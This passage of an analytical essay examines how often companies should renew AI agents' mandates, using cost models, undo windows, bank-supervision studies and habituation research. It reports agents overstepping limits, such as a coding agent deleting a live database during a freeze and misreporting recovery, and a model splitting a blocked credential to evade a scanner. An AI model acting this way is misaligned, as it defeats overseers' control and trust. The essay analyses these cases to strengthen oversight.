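If reviewing the orders and cancelling the bad ones takes half a day, the company must renew the mandate at least every 2.5 days. The square-root rule, which is based only on cost, gave 4.5 days. On that schedule, the company would be too late to cancel anything from the first two days of each interval, or 44% of the agent's orders. With monthly renewal, it would be too late for 92%.

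### What the window saves

The square-root rule treated every wasted dollar as lost for good. If the company can still cancel orders that are up to 2.5 days old when a review begins, a deviation costs it only the orders older than that. Call those 2.5 days w. For any interval longer than w, the daily cost becomes:

daily cost = c/T + rh(T − w)²/(2T)

This is lowest at T = √(2c/(rh) + w²). For intervals shorter than w, the company loses nothing to deviations and pays only for reviews. With $100 reviews and a deviation every 50 days, the total daily cost is:

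| Renewal interval | Deviations waste $500 a day | Deviations waste $50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | $218 | $218 |
| 2.5 days | $40 | $40 |
| 4.5 days | $27 | $467 |
| 7 days | $29 | $1,461 |

For the ordinary buying agent, the cheapest renewal interval is 5.1 days, at $26 a day. Renewing every 2.5 days costs $14 a day more and ensures that no bad order becomes final, but that may not be worth the extra money when the orders are for stationery.

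The argument is much stronger for the agent that signs supplier contracts, if the company can cancel those for three days too. The cheapest renewal interval is then 2.54 days, almost exactly the longest the undo window allows. The company pays about $40 a day, compared with $447 when it could cancel nothing and had to renew every 11 hours. So a dependable undo window lets a company renew a dangerous agent's mandate less often than the stakes alone would require, as long as it always renews before the window closes.

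These figures assume perfect reviews, but reviewers miss things when they are tired or have a lot to read, so the company may want more than one review inside the window. If each review catches half of the bad orders it covers, renewing every 1.25 days gives the manager two chances to catch each one while it can still be cancelled. Both reviews would miss it a quarter of the time (½ × ½). To miss fewer than one in 20 bad orders, the company would need five reviews inside the window, one every 12 hours. Each review takes half a day, so this schedule would take up all of the manager's time.

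The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the reviews are independent, so that missing an order on Monday makes the manager no more likely to miss it on Tuesday. An order for 4,000 boxes that looked reasonable on Monday will probably look reasonable on Tuesday, and in the worst case the second review adds nothing. Using a different person for the second review, or a different method such as comparing orders with the stock used, would bring the result closer to a quarter.

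### Actions that cannot wait for a review

Some actions can't be reversed days later. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, distinguishes actions that can be reversed from those that can only be compensated for, for instance by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. It treats others, such as deleting an account's archives, as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much. To set a renewal interval, a company needs to know how long its agent's actions can still be reversed or compensated for.

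The undo-window rule was designed for actions that can be reversed for a known period, such as an order that a supplier lets the buyer cancel within three days.

Other actions can still be reversed later, but at a cost that rises with delay. Suppose a supplier always takes goods back but charges 5% of the price for each day since the order. If the agent wastes $500 a day on unwanted goods, reversing a deviation that lasted L days costs $12.50 × L². This cost grows in the same way as the compounding harm discussed earlier, so the cube-root formula applies and gives a best interval of 8.4 days. Because the supplier never stops accepting returns, the ordinary weighing of costs works well enough.

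Some actions become irreversible immediately. If the agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to another, a manager who reviews the mandate an hour later can't undo the disclosure. No renewal interval protects against the first such email, though a review may prevent a second. The company has to either approve these messages before the agent sends them or forbid them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it deserves beforehand.

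Irreversible actions may be common. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a five-level scale for actions: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They suggest that an agent should never take an irreversible action on its own. They applied the scale to 536 agent tools, 203 of which change something, and their draft labels rate 115 of those 203 (57%) as irreversible. This count doesn't show how often agents use the tools, but a company that relied on renewal alone would leave many possible irreversible actions uncovered.

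### The Replit database

An accident in July 2025 shows how easily people can misjudge which actions are irreversible. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. He had also not realised that the agent's development work and his live business shared a single database.

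The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin first repeated this claim, then wrote that it was wrong and that Replit's rollback feature had worked. Fortune also reports that he recovered the data, but describes the recovery as manual. Although the deletion was a serious failure, the loss was temporary.

The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said rollbacks covered database changes. Rollback had been available all along, but Lemkin might have let the option expire if he had believed the agent. A company should therefore find out how to reverse an agent's actions before the agent starts work, and shouldn't rely on the agent for the answer.

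Renewing the mandate more often would not have prevented the deletion, which took seconds, but it could have helped if nobody had noticed the loss. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on one of its plans now get seven days of history for a live database. If a review took half a day, a company on that plan would have to renew the mandate at least every 6.5 days to be sure of finding a deletion in time to restore the data. Replit's chief executive announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones, which does more to prevent this accident than any renewal interval could.

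### A posting that others had already used

Formally reversing an action may not undo its effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model found a significant improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission, and the model made one.

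OpenAI quickly closed the submission. By then several other contestants had seen and used the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from another AI model, Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

This leak probably did little harm, since the contest exists to spread such improvements. But if the buying agent posted a supplier's confidential prices, deleting the post would be just as ineffective. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class anything an agent deliberately delivers to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. They consider a change fully restorable only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can put it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

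When a company lists how long each of its agent's actions can be undone, it should count only the time in which it can still prevent the consequences. A supplier may accept cancellation of a custom order for three days but start making it after one. If the company cancels after that first day, the supplier may refuse to quote as low a price next time, so the company should list one day for that order.

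### Making the window longer

A company that can't review every 2.5 days can lengthen the window, most directly by delaying execution. If the buying agent holds each order for two days before sending it, the company has five days to stop it, so a renewal every 4.5 days fits inside the window.

The delay is cheap in this example. The longer schedule cuts the cost of reviews from $40 a day to $22, and the company can still stop every bad order. The company must keep two more days of supplies, worth $4,000 if the agent spends $2,000 a day. If storage and tied-up money cost 10% a year, holding those supplies costs about $1.10 a day. Urgent orders could still go out immediately with the manager's approval.

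Holding orders in a queue also makes a lapse of the mandate safer, because queued orders are then never sent, while orders the agent has already placed become final.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a model working within the agreed scope should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. It should prefer actions it can easily reverse itself to those the user would have to reverse. Besides the backups and reversal notes mentioned earlier, OpenAI recommended a successful trial run before the real action. In its example, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead so the user can recover them.

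A buying agent could similarly mark a supplier as inactive instead of deleting its record, order a small batch before a large one, or choose a monthly contract over a yearly one. The monthly contract might mean giving up a discount, but the company could end it sooner. Mowshowitz reported that users have been able to set OpenAI's principle aside since October 2026, so a company that depends on these precautions should write them into the mandate.

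*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests tools that would also make these reviews quicker: a log with an undo button beside each reversible action, regular snapshots, and a simulation that shows the expected changes before anything happens. Quicker reviews would take less of the manager's time and could also be less frequent. If the manager can review and cancel in two hours instead of 12, the longest safe interval rises from 2.5 days to 2.9.

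Restoring a backup to undo an agent's mistake can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by changing a file after an agent had edited it and then trying to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work every time. A method that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

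The same problem affects whole databases. Replit warns that restoring a backup replaces a customer's current data, which can then be recovered only with help from its support staff. If the buying agent spends $2,000 a day and the company restores a six-day-old copy of its purchasing records, the restored copy will lack the $12,000 of orders placed since. Even with seven days of backups, a restore loses more records with each day that passes, and the company should include that loss when deciding how long to wait.

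### Unknown windows, gradual changes and rushed reviews

A fair objection is that companies often don't know how long an action can be undone. Even with a closed browser tab, what can be recovered depends on the browser and the kind of text editor. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text from a richer editor was lost in all three. The common standard for connecting agents to tools lets a toolmaker flag a tool as destructive, but has no flag for how long its effects can be reversed.

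The cautious approach is to treat an action as irreversible until someone has shown otherwise, as Waghmare and Sufi's system does with tools it doesn't recognise. But this caution can interrupt many runs that would have succeeded anyway. They applied a version of the system to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, with a rule that it should ask a person before any action it rated compensable or worse. It would have asked 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption.

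People may also disagree about the ratings. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, his ratings matched 75 of them and were stricter for 67. Where possible, it is better to measure the window for reversing an action. The company can place an ordinary order, cancel it on the third day and see whether the refund arrives. One such test covers hundreds of similar orders, at least until the supplier changes its terms.

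Many small reversible acts can add up to something irreversible. Suppose the agent finds slightly lower prices at a new wholesaler and moves a few orders there each week. The company could cancel any one of them. After four months the old wholesaler, having lost most of the business, withdraws the company's discount and gives its delivery slot to someone else. The manager reviewed every order while it could still be canceled and had no reason to cancel any of them.

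OpenAI had a related problem with its long-running model, whose steps could each look acceptable but together lead to a result that nobody would have approved. It added a monitor that examines the whole course of the work and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about those cases. The monitor also checked for a model breaking its limits, so it may miss a buying agent that drifts towards a cheaper wholesaler without breaking any.

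For gradual changes, the company can set limits on the overall position. For example, it might require approval before any supplier's share of spending falls by more than a quarter. At each renewal, the manager should also compare the current position with the original, as with slowly rising prices. These measures help only with changes that somebody thought to track, so the undo-window rule is still weakest for gradual changes.

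The rule can also require reviews that nobody could do well. If one supplier accepts cancellations for only four hours and a review takes 12, no interval is short enough for the review to finish in time. Even a 2.5-day interval can run out on a weekend, as a spending limit can. A manager who must rush through every order to meet a deadline may miss the mistakes the review was meant to catch.

Supporters can answer that the rule refers to the shortest window that matters. The company can ignore a four-hour window on a $40 box of pens. If a $20,000 order has a four-hour window, the company should treat the order as irreversible and require approval before the agent places it. The agent can also hold weekend orders until Monday.

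The company could go further and separate checking recent orders from renewing the mandate. Someone might spend 15 minutes each morning checking orders above $1,000, and the agent couldn't place more until they had finished. The manager would reconsider the suppliers, limits and stock targets once a month. These orders would still be checked while they could be undone, in a small fraction of the time needed for a full renewal every 2.5 days. The undo window would then determine only how often someone checked the orders, so the company would need another reason for renewing the mandate monthly.

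## What is lost when the interval is too long

The company can lose money by leaving the buying agent's mandate unexamined for too long, even if someone checks the agent's large orders every morning. A mistake in the smaller orders can continue for months. The company's needs can change while the agent keeps restocking to last January's targets. The agent may also follow its instructions less reliably as the record of its past work grows. These losses build up at different speeds, and more frequent renewal isn't the best remedy for all of them.

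### Mistakes that run for longer

The square-root rule already accounts for mistakes that go unnoticed. With the buying agent's figures, the average deviation costs about $1,100 if the company renews the mandate every 4.5 days and $22,500 if it renews every 90. This assumes that a review finds the problem and stops it. There is little good evidence on whether real reviews do so, and the best of it concerns banks.

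US regulators send examiners to each bank to assess its capital, loans, management and earnings, among other things. The law requires an examination at least every 12 months, but a bank under a certain size and in good condition can go 18 months. Comparing banks on the two schedules would be misleading, because regulators examine risky banks more often. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by studying only banks that met every condition for the longer interval other than size, such as good ratings, enough capital and no recent takeover. Among these, a bank just under the size limit could wait 18 months, while a nearly identical bank just over it had to be examined at least every 12.

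The limit also moved during the years they studied, from $250 million in assets to $500 million. A bank with $300 million was over the limit in 2005 and under it a few years later. This let Rezende and Wu separate the effect of examinations from anything else that changes when a bank reaches a certain size. Between 1994 and 2012, being over the limit shortened the time between examinations by an average of 98 days. They estimated what a gap 100 days shorter did for a bank:

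| Measure | Effect of a gap 100 days shorter | Average bank |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | +1.68 percentage points | about 12% |
| Overdue and other non-performing loans, as a share of all loans | −0.64 points | about 1% |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | −0.09 points | about 0.4% |
| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of all loans | −0.16 points | about 0.4% |

When they ignored the size limit and compared banks directly, they found almost no effect, which shows how much the choice of method matters.

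The effect on non-performing loans is suspiciously large. Small banks typically went 500 to 550 days between examinations, so 100 days is about a fifth of the gap. If examinations only cut mistakes short, as in the model behind the square-root rule, they should reduce losses by a fifth at most. Write-offs fell by about that much, but non-performing loans fell by almost two-thirds of their average level. Bad lending may compound, or bankers may lend more carefully when they expect an examiner soon. The estimate may also be too high. (Rezende and Wu both worked for the Federal Reserve Board, one of the regulators.)

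A separate natural experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a cut in supervision that was unrelated to how risky the institutions were. Afterwards, the institutions made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and were more likely to fail. The failures also cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent institutions. That delay closely resembles the case where an agent keeps deviating from its mandate because nobody has checked.

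In 2018 the size limit rose from $1 billion to $3 billion, according to the rule from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The ABA Banking Journal (2018) reported that regulators expected that the longer cycle "should not appreciably increase" these banks' risk of failure. No published study seems to have tested that prediction, and in 2026 the federal bank regulatory agencies raised the limit again, to $6 billion.

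The nearest evidence concerns another part of the same 2018 law, which eased oversight of large bank holding companies. Yilmaz (2023) found that the affected companies became riskier, both individually and for the financial system. They also became more profitable and spent less on compliance, whereas Rezende and Wu had found that closer supervision raised profits. The data end in early 2020, so they may not show what the extra risk eventually cost. They are also weak evidence about examination intervals, because the law changed oversight of these companies in other ways.

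The direction of these results probably carries over to AI agents, but the size of the effect doesn't. A bank examination ends with ratings, a letter explaining what to fix and sometimes a formal penalty, and bankers may tidy up their lending beforehand. A buying agent probably won't compare prices more carefully as its renewal approaches, so a review has to help mainly by finding mistakes. A company also can't use a comparison of 12-month and 18-month intervals to decide whether to renew weekly or monthly.

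Every bank in Rezende and Wu's comparison had already earned a good rating, and those banks still did worse when examiners came less often. A company that sets intervals by risk, and so gives its well-rated agents longer ones, should expect those agents to do somewhat worse too.

The cost of a buying agent's unnoticed mistake depends on how much the agent orders before someone finds it. That is a reason to measure the renewal interval in money spent or orders placed rather than in days. Where suppliers accept cancellations, the cancellation period is an even better guide, because a mistake found before it ends costs very little.

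### Mandates that outlive their purpose

An agent can follow its mandate perfectly and still do something nobody wants any more, because the task is finished, the principal has changed its mind or the world has changed. For instance, it might keep buying furniture for an office that opened last month.

Suppose something that should change the buying agent's mandate happens every 200 days on average, and each renewal brings the mandate fully up to date. The chance that the mandate is still right after T days is then e^(−T/200), which gives:

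| Renewal interval | Chance the mandate is out of date by the next renewal | Share of time the agent works under an out-of-date mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14% | 7% |
| 90 days | 36% | 19% |
| 365 days | 84% | 54% |

With yearly renewal, the agent spends more than half its time working from instructions that the company would no longer give.

The amount the agent buys doesn't affect any of these figures, so a spending limit has no advantage here. The undo window doesn't help either, because a manager who checks each order against the old stock targets has no reason to cancel it. A fixed calendar suits this loss best. Somebody still has to set the date, though a risk rating can justify an earlier one for an agent whose outdated orders would be expensive.

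### The United Nations' undated mandates

The United Nations (UN) has long had mandates with no renewal date. Since 1946, its member states have issued more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements that give instructions to UN bodies. Secretary-General António Guterres's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) covers the nearly 4,000 of these documents that UN departments cited to justify their latest budgets. More than 85% had no instructions on when to review or end the mandate.

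More than 30% of the subjects of UN General Assembly resolutions in 1990 still had resolutions in 2024. Since 2010, over half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been very or extremely similar to earlier versions. Departments also cited, about 50 times, mandates that appear inactive, including the Millennium Development Goals, which had a deadline of 2015. Guterres told the Assembly that "effective reviews are the exception, not the rule" (Global Issues, *A mandate for change*, 2025).

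These figures are less damning than they look. Fifty citations can involve at most 50 documents, or just over 1% of the total. Many subjects recur because the problems do, and Guterres acknowledged that repeated discussions are often productive. He also described a tendency to renew by default even where the instructions for review are clear, so missing dates can't be the whole explanation. The review doesn't compare mandates with and without end dates. Chen (2025), in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, objected that the review lumps different kinds of mandate together, and suggested that it might let the Secretary-General avoid confronting departments about how they work, which he already has the authority to do.

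In 2005, UN member states called for a review of every mandate more than five years old. Officials began examining them one by one, which Guterres now calls "an ultimately unmanageable process", and achieved little. By his account, the problems have grown worse in the 20 years since. A company that sets up 200 agents over several years without renewal dates could face a similar backlog, and by then the people who wrote many of the mandates may have left. Giving each mandate a renewal date from the start spreads out the reviews.

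Member states have since moved cautiously towards setting dates. On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on mandates, which also continued a working group on the subject, according to the United Nations. *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026) reproduces the text, in which members commit to writing review clauses and timelines into mandates but to including clauses for ending a mandate only "as appropriate".

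Some resistance to automatic endings is reasonable. In a joint submission published by the human rights organisation ISHR (2026), campaign groups argued that standard expiry dates shouldn't decide whether human rights mandates continue, and that the views of victims and others whom a mandate protects should come first. Similarly, a company can ask the technicians who use the gloves before it lets a buying agent's mandate lapse.

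### Whether agents lose hold of their instructions

At each step, a language model works from a text containing its instructions and a record of what has happened since. As the record grows, the instructions become a smaller part of the text. If the text gets too long for the model to read, software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a process called *compaction*.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After it trained its long-running model to remember them better, the model followed its users' wishes for longer. OpenAI gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains, but the finding comes from the company's use of its own model for real work.

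In controlled experiments, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. They gave each model a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then used news stories and emails from unhappy investors to push it towards a conflicting goal, such as profit. Their main drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in line with the original goal, compared with a run without pressure. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

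When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift considerably. In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more the longer they had spent on profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

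The models were worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones. A buying agent with the same weakness might stop placing new orders with a supplier it has been told to drop, but leave the weekly deliveries running.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so length alone didn't explain the drift. Drift increased when they replaced the agent's own replies with gibberish. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in the record, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

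Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered well, so the effect depends on the task. A company that upgrades its buying agent should therefore avoid giving the new model the old one's full history.

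Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, much as a manager might at renewal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents agents similarly acting on an outdated fact or rule even though the update is in the text they are given. Editing a mandate may therefore not be enough to change what an agent does. Starting the agent on a fresh record after each renewal is safer.

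AI agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a software problem to investigate, along with simple formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn of the conversation but only 33% at the sixteenth, though it included a required reference number every time. Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models he examined rule by rule, showed almost no decline. A mandate's limits are mostly prohibitions, but nobody knows whether compliance with a rule like "never buy from this supplier" would decline as quickly as compliance with a ban on bullet points.

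Compaction causes trouble for more recent models too. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes long tasks that agents had completed successfully, summarises the history partway through and has a model finish the job. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. These scores don't measure whether the agent kept to its limits. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how a summary written to help an agent continue its current job may leave out a standing prohibition, after which the agent does what it had earlier refused to do.

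Newer models still have the problem, though less than the models of 2024 did and mostly under harder conditions. But much of what agents do wrong has nothing to do with long runs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. The models that were best at the tasks overstepped their limits in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting, early on, data they didn't need. Because every task included a forbidden shortcut, these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Still, the timing suggests that a new agent should have its first review soon after it starts, even if later intervals are longer.

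Some agents also kept working after they should have stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this at least once on 20% of the tasks, which is another reason to have software outside the model enforce the expiry date.

If fading instructions were the only concern, a company should set the renewal interval in steps or amount of text instead of days. An agent that starts each morning with a fresh copy of its mandate could run for a year without this problem, while one that works non-stop might have it by the afternoon. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test built on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, restating the rules partway through restored models' original performance, but it then declined faster than before. Reminders may therefore have to become more frequent as a run goes on. Software can easily supply them without involving a manager, whose time they would otherwise take up, so fading instructions are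 a weak argument for renewing the mandate more often.

### Whether logs and alarms are enough

A company might hope to avoid frequent renewals by keeping good records and setting alarms for anything unusual. Bank regulators took a similar approach when they raised the size limit in 2026, saying they would keep monitoring banks remotely between examinations.

There is decent evidence that this kind of monitoring works. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) studies an automated system at Brazil's central bank. When supervisors acted on its findings, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risks they had reported and lent less to weak borrowers. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examines the opposite case, in which small US bank holding companies were required to report less. The companies lost market value, partly because they spent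 more on private audits and internal controls to compensate.

Alarms could catch many of a buying agent's mistakes within hours, so a sudden jump in the price of gloves shouldn't go unnoticed until the monthly renewal. But the banks in Rezende and Wu's study filed regular financial reports throughout, and more frequent examinations still helped. This suggests that reports and alarms don't replace examinations, at least for banks.

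Alarms are also weakest against gradual change. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift is hard to detect as it happens because it emerges from actions that each look plausible. In Gamage's experiment, a monitor that looked only for the required reference number would have found nothing wrong while the model was breaking other rules. An agent may even work around an alarm. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. (Automated monitors that examine a whole run can catch some of this.)

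The larger gap is that logs and alarms only compare an agent's actions with its mandate. Surapani and colleagues want every important action to be traceable to what a person delegated, so that the person can intervene or contest it afterwards. Such a record can prove that the agent was authorised to stock the third floor, but not that the company still wants it stocked. The company could connect the agent to its property records, so that closing a floor triggers a renewal. That would catch changes recorded there, but not a manager's growing doubt that the agent is worth its cost.

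Suppose alarms catch all of the buying agent's own mistakes at once, so that renewal has to deal only with changes that make the mandate out of date, which happen every 200 days. If each change wastes $500 a day, the square-root rule gives a best renewal interval of roughly 8.9 days, up only slightly from 4.5. If each wastes $50 a day, because the agent is buying slightly too much of something the company still uses, the best interval is about 28 days. That would justify monthly renewal even if the morning checks and alarms caught everything else.

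## Whether frequent renewal turns approval into a reflex

The arguments for a short renewal interval depend on the operations manager examining the buying agent's mandate as carefully at a daily renewal as at a monthly one. But a manager who has renewed it 50 times without finding a problem may start to approve it out of habit, without examining it. If this *reflexive approval* is strong enough, a company that renews more often will find problems later. Most of the evidence comes from permission prompts, which each cover a single action, so it may not fully apply to renewals.

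### A dangerous command among routine ones

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company made *auto mode* the default on several plans. In this mode, software checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company compared the software with people before making the change.

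A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no harm. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

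| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

(Anthropic published the 6 and the 800. The other two counts follow from its totals.)

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

The decline suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive, but it explains only a small part of their failure to catch dangerous commands. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. If everyone had stayed that alert throughout, testers would have caught about 17% instead of 13.6%.

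Real users might do better, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been quick clickers from the start, in which case the fall to 5% overstates the effect of repetition. And Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) readily accepted that constant confirmation prompts make people careless. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of its resistance to attackers.

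People did much better in another experiment. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Yan described the actions in plain language, and more than a third of them exceeded the request, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one bad command in a long series. Both differences probably helped, so 13.6% is not a general limit on what human reviewers can notice.

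### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

The steps people take to avoid permission prompts are more telling. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Surapani and colleagues warned about such broad standing approval.

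A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent deserves a longer renewal interval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Plans may get more scrutiny because they come less often, but they are also easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts typically show a command without its effects on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while it is still easy to change course. People may also reject a plan just to improve it, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they notice something dangerous.

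A renewal request can resemble a permission prompt or a plan. An email to the operations manager with a button marked "renew" is a permission prompt with larger consequences. A request that sets out what the agent bought, which limits it came close to and what has changed at the company is much more like a plan.

Even a full account of the agent's work doesn't guarantee a good review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps, interspersed with summaries, missed small errors with large effects. A manager who scrolls through 300 orders could easily miss such errors too.

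Reviews of AI-written code give some idea of what happens when people repeatedly judge whole pieces of work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

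The agents received updates during those months, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the code had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Even if habit explains the whole change, reviewers approved only 42% of the agents' work in the last tenth of their reviews, far below the 97% for permission prompts.

How carefully people check also depends on what they think is at stake. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews in which people said they checked AI output more when a task mattered and less when they were short of time. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", one said. A manager may therefore skim the renewal for an agent that orders stationery, however often it comes up, but read every line for one that signs supplier contracts.

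### Alarms that drivers cancel without thinking

Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*. Railways are a good place to look for it because train drivers have to acknowledge the same alarms every day. Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab as a train approaches a signal at caution or stop, then applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button. Its designers assumed that a driver who pressed the button had noticed the signal.

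McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, surveyed 277 train drivers, of whom 56% reported having cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Few did so daily. In a small sample of recordings, drivers pressed the cancel button before the horn sounded in seven of 11 cases. When they waited for the horn, they responded in 0.6 seconds on average.

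Pressing early isn't always careless, since a driver may have seen the track equipment ahead and know what is coming. But accident records show that the habit can be dangerous. Between 1996 and 2002, trains most often passed stop signals because the driver had correctly cancelled the warning for an earlier caution signal but then failed to brake. In the same way, a company with a year of punctual renewal signatures knows that someone signed each time, but not whether they reviewed the mandate.

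The experimental evidence is weaker. For *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) put nine locomotive engineers in a simulator for up to six hours each, watched more than 43 hours of video and saw no habituation. We can learn little from nine people over a single day about a habit that may take months to form, and the researchers recommended repeating the work on real locomotives. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every repeated request soon becomes a reflex.

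Engineers have mostly tried to change the alarm itself, not just how often it sounds. After a fatal collision in Kansas in which a train driver had probably fallen asleep, the US National Transportation Safety Board called for an alertness device that "cannot be reset by reflex action" (*Safety Recommendation*, 1999). *Literature review on cognitive impacts of cab warning systems*, by Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, recommends accurate and informative warnings, with different buttons for different situations.

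A company could design its renewal form on the same principle. The manager might have to re-enter each spending limit and name the order that looked least justified, instead of clicking a button. This would take a few more minutes and be harder to do without reading. A manager could still copy last month's answers, much as employees make tiny changes to an expired password.

### Looking for something that is rarely there

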